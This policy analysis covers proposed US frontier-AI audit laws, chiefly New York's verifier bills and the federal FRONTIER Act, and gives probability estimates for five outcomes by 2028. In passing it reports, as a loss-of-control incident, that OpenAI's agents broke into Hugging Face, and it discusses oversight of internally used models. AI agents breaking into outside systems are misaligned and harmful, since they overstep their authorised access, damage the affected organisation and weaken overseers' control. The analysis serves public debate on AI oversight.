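The bills are stricter than the Illinois law. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, and state officials could read the full, unredacted report. The verifier would also have to check whether the developer's redactions were lawful, whether its public statements conflict with the findings, and where its safety framework is too vague to assess. In the dispute over OpenAI's missing risk tiers, a verifier would have had to report whether OpenAI broke its framework or the framework was unclear. From 2029, developers could hire only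 state-accredited verifiers.

Both bills expire when the legislature's two-year session ends in December 2026, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets up three tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it:

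| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly audit; send the government regular summaries of internal-use risk |
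| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

The spending test would cover a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has too little revenue to meet the states' $500 million threshold.

Like the one in Illinois, the yearly audit tests whether a developer followed its own framework. But auditors would have a right to access "personnel" and "systems" as well as documents, so a developer could hardly refuse interviews. The bill is inconsistent about redaction. One clause requires the developer to send officials a redacted audit report, while another requires it to send the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

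Under the bill, the licensed verifier would have the harder job of judging whether the developer's safeguards make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody can measure either well, so two competent verifiers could disagree. Still, the verifier would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, and would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, at first for up to 45 days. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The state laws include neither the power to order suspensions nor the power to set these requirements.

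Some other provisions are stronger than the states'. A loss of control would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July break-in at Hugging Face. Developers could be fined up to $1 million for each day a violation continued, so a report 90 days late could cost $90 million. The ban on false statements is weaker, because it covers only statements that a developer knows to be inaccurate in the reports published with new models.

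### What the states would lose

In exchange, the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The word "new" could lead to lawsuits, since a state might argue that a law already in force is not new.

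General consumer law would still apply, so California could probably continue its suit against OpenAI. AB 2013, California's training-data law, would probably stay in force too. The sponsors' June draft would have overridden it, according to the Washington Examiner, but the July bill covers training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk.

This narrower pre-emption won over some critics. The Institute for Law & AI had argued that Congress should not pass the June draft as written. In July, its researcher Charlie Bullock called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements released by Rep. Trahan's office. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, opposed the draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. OpenAI backs the audit requirement.

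In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the pre-emption and to the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The June draft had protected whistleblowers, but the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that under the July bill an employee could report an incident to the Under Secretary but would not be protected from being fired for it.

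As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the FRONTIER Act since the House sent it to two committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so in practice it is a draft for the next Congress.

### Five outcomes

The percentages below are rough judgements about the end of 2028:

| Outcome | Chance | Sign that it is happening |
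|---|---|---|
| The public gets a summary, and auditors and governments get the detail | 85% | Published audit reports leave out the evidence for their main conclusions |
| Congress passes one rule that displaces the state frontier laws | 40% | A bill with pre-emption clears a committee in 2027 with votes from both parties |
| The first audits are mostly box-ticking | 60% | Nearly every developer passes, while frameworks contain fewer promises that anyone can check |
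| A leading developer uses a model for six months or more that is much stronger than anything it sells | 70% | The gap between first internal use and release grows |
| Anyone can download a model as capable as the best closed model of December 2026 | 90% | Open models stay within a few months of closed ones |

### A summary for the public

The first outcome is the best supported because nearly every rule in force or under discussion leads to it. Illinois will let developers redact their audit reports, the EU's code sends most information to officials, and even the stricter New York bills would exempt the verifier's full report from public-records requests. The same thing happened without any law in METR's November assessment of Anthropic, where Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

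Developers want to protect trade secrets, and governments don't want to publish instructions for attackers. An auditor that wants to keep its access also has little reason to fight over whether a paragraph is published. Litigation is the main pressure toward disclosure. If California's suit reaches trial, the trial could reveal documents that no transparency law would have made public. Legislators could also require developers to publish a minimum set of results, but neither New York's bills nor the FRONTIER Act would require enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

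### One federal rule

The November midterms made a federal law more likely. Democrats won both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer to lead the Senate's Democrats, wants mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies. In a letter, Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for a "day-one plan" that includes third-party evaluation (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). More than half of midterm voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*). That figure probably overstates interest in audits, since many voters may have been thinking about their electricity bills.

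The White House and Democrats also have an obvious deal to make. The White House wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, and Democrats want binding duties on developers. The FRONTIER Act offers something to both. It would also give companies a single national standard, which *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Obernolte's office, 2026) presents as the alternative to a patchwork of state rules.

 

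But passing it will be hard. Hickenlooper expects at most 56 Democratic seats in the Senate, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Trump could also veto the bill. His June executive order made early government access to models voluntary and cut the access period to 30 days, from 90 in earlier drafts (Akin Gump, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, 2026). In July, Bullock called passing a bill like the FRONTIER Act "a pretty heavy lift". Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats may also decide they now have enough power to demand audits without giving up the state laws.

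Even if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as early as September 2027, the yearly audits would not be due to start until September 2028. The rules for licensing verifiers would be due in March 2028, and the largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, so many might not do so until 2029. AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Without that change, the Act might block the Illinois audit duty before it began in January 2028, and no developer would have to hire an auditor until the federal duty started in September 2028.

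If Congress does nothing, more states will probably act. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex in September that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". Virginia and Connecticut have already set up working groups and pilot programmes on auditing and verification.

### Audits as box-ticking

The Illinois audit will check whether developers kept promises they wrote themselves, and the developers will choose and pay the auditors. An auditor that has never trained a model will also find it easier to confirm that a test took place than to judge whether the test was good. These conditions make it more likely that every developer will pass.

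The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers could do better. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation likes the bill because verifiers could update their methods as models change, whereas technical standards written into law could not be updated this way. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a fix. This rule would encourage verifiers to look for problems, but it could also encourage them to list every conceivable one, which would make their reports long and hard to act on.

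How strict the audits are would depend heavily on who licenses the verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong post, notes that the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. A Secretary who disliked audits could choose someone willing to license lenient verifiers.

The 60% estimate is less certain than the others because Illinois sets no deadline for the first audits, so few may be finished by the end of 2028.

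### Models that never come out

Developers already have models that the public cannot use. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, for example, drew on test scores for models the company had not released. If AI keeps speeding up research at Anthropic, each month of delay in releasing a model will leave the public models further behind. Brundage and colleagues warned in January that developers might keep their most dangerous models for internal use.

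Withholding a dangerous model may be the right decision, but the public then loses most of what it would have learned about the model. A developer has to publish a report when it releases a model, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model it only uses internally. Outside researchers can't test that model either. The company could use it to build the next one, and the public might see only the weaker models that the company chose to sell.

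The strongest pressure on companies not to hold back their best models is financial. Training costs billions of dollars, and a company that holds back its best model may lose customers to a competitor that sells its own. Developers could respond by selling a weaker version, which would bring in revenue without revealing much about the original.

Governments are likely to get more information than the public. The state laws already require summaries of internal-use risk, and the FRONTIER Act would extend verifiers' assessments and emergency orders to internal use. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in October that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. It describes the proposal as a way to give Washington a closer look, so the proposal might do little to inform the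 public.

### Wider release of open weights

Mozilla estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones. Even if that gap grew to a year and a half, anyone could download a model as capable as today's best closed ones before the end of 2028. Chinese developers, chipmakers and businesses that want to run their own models all have reasons to keep open releases going. In his letter, Hickenlooper also asks how Congress can promote open-source innovation, so some Democrats who want stricter rules do not want to end open releases.

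A serious attack using a downloaded model could change that quickly. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to stop releasing a model, but the order would not bind anyone who already had a copy and was not working with the developer. Officials would therefore have a reason to act before the developer released the weights, when the evidence of danger was weakest.

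Even if developers release the weights of more models, the chance that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases the weights of its most capable model by the end of 2028 is probably below 5%.

### Which outcomes fit together

All five outcomes could happen together. In late 2028, someone might be able to download a model better than anything on sale in 2026 and read a two-page summary of OpenAI's federal audit, yet know almost nothing about the model OpenAI's researchers were using that day. The first and fourth are especially compatible, and there is a better than even chance that both happen.

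Some outcomes would make others more or less likely. If companies don't release their strongest models, developers of open models can no longer train on their outputs, and the four-month gap may widen. A federal law with licensed verifiers would make box-ticking less likely, but one that kept only the yearly compliance audit and overrode state rules would make it more likely, because New York could no longer try something stricter.

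The estimate for Congress could change fastest. Obernolte and Trahan took seven weeks to turn their draft into a bill, and two days before they introduced it, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Another, more damaging break-in could lead Congress to pass a law within months, perhaps with stronger public reporting requirements than any bill now pending.
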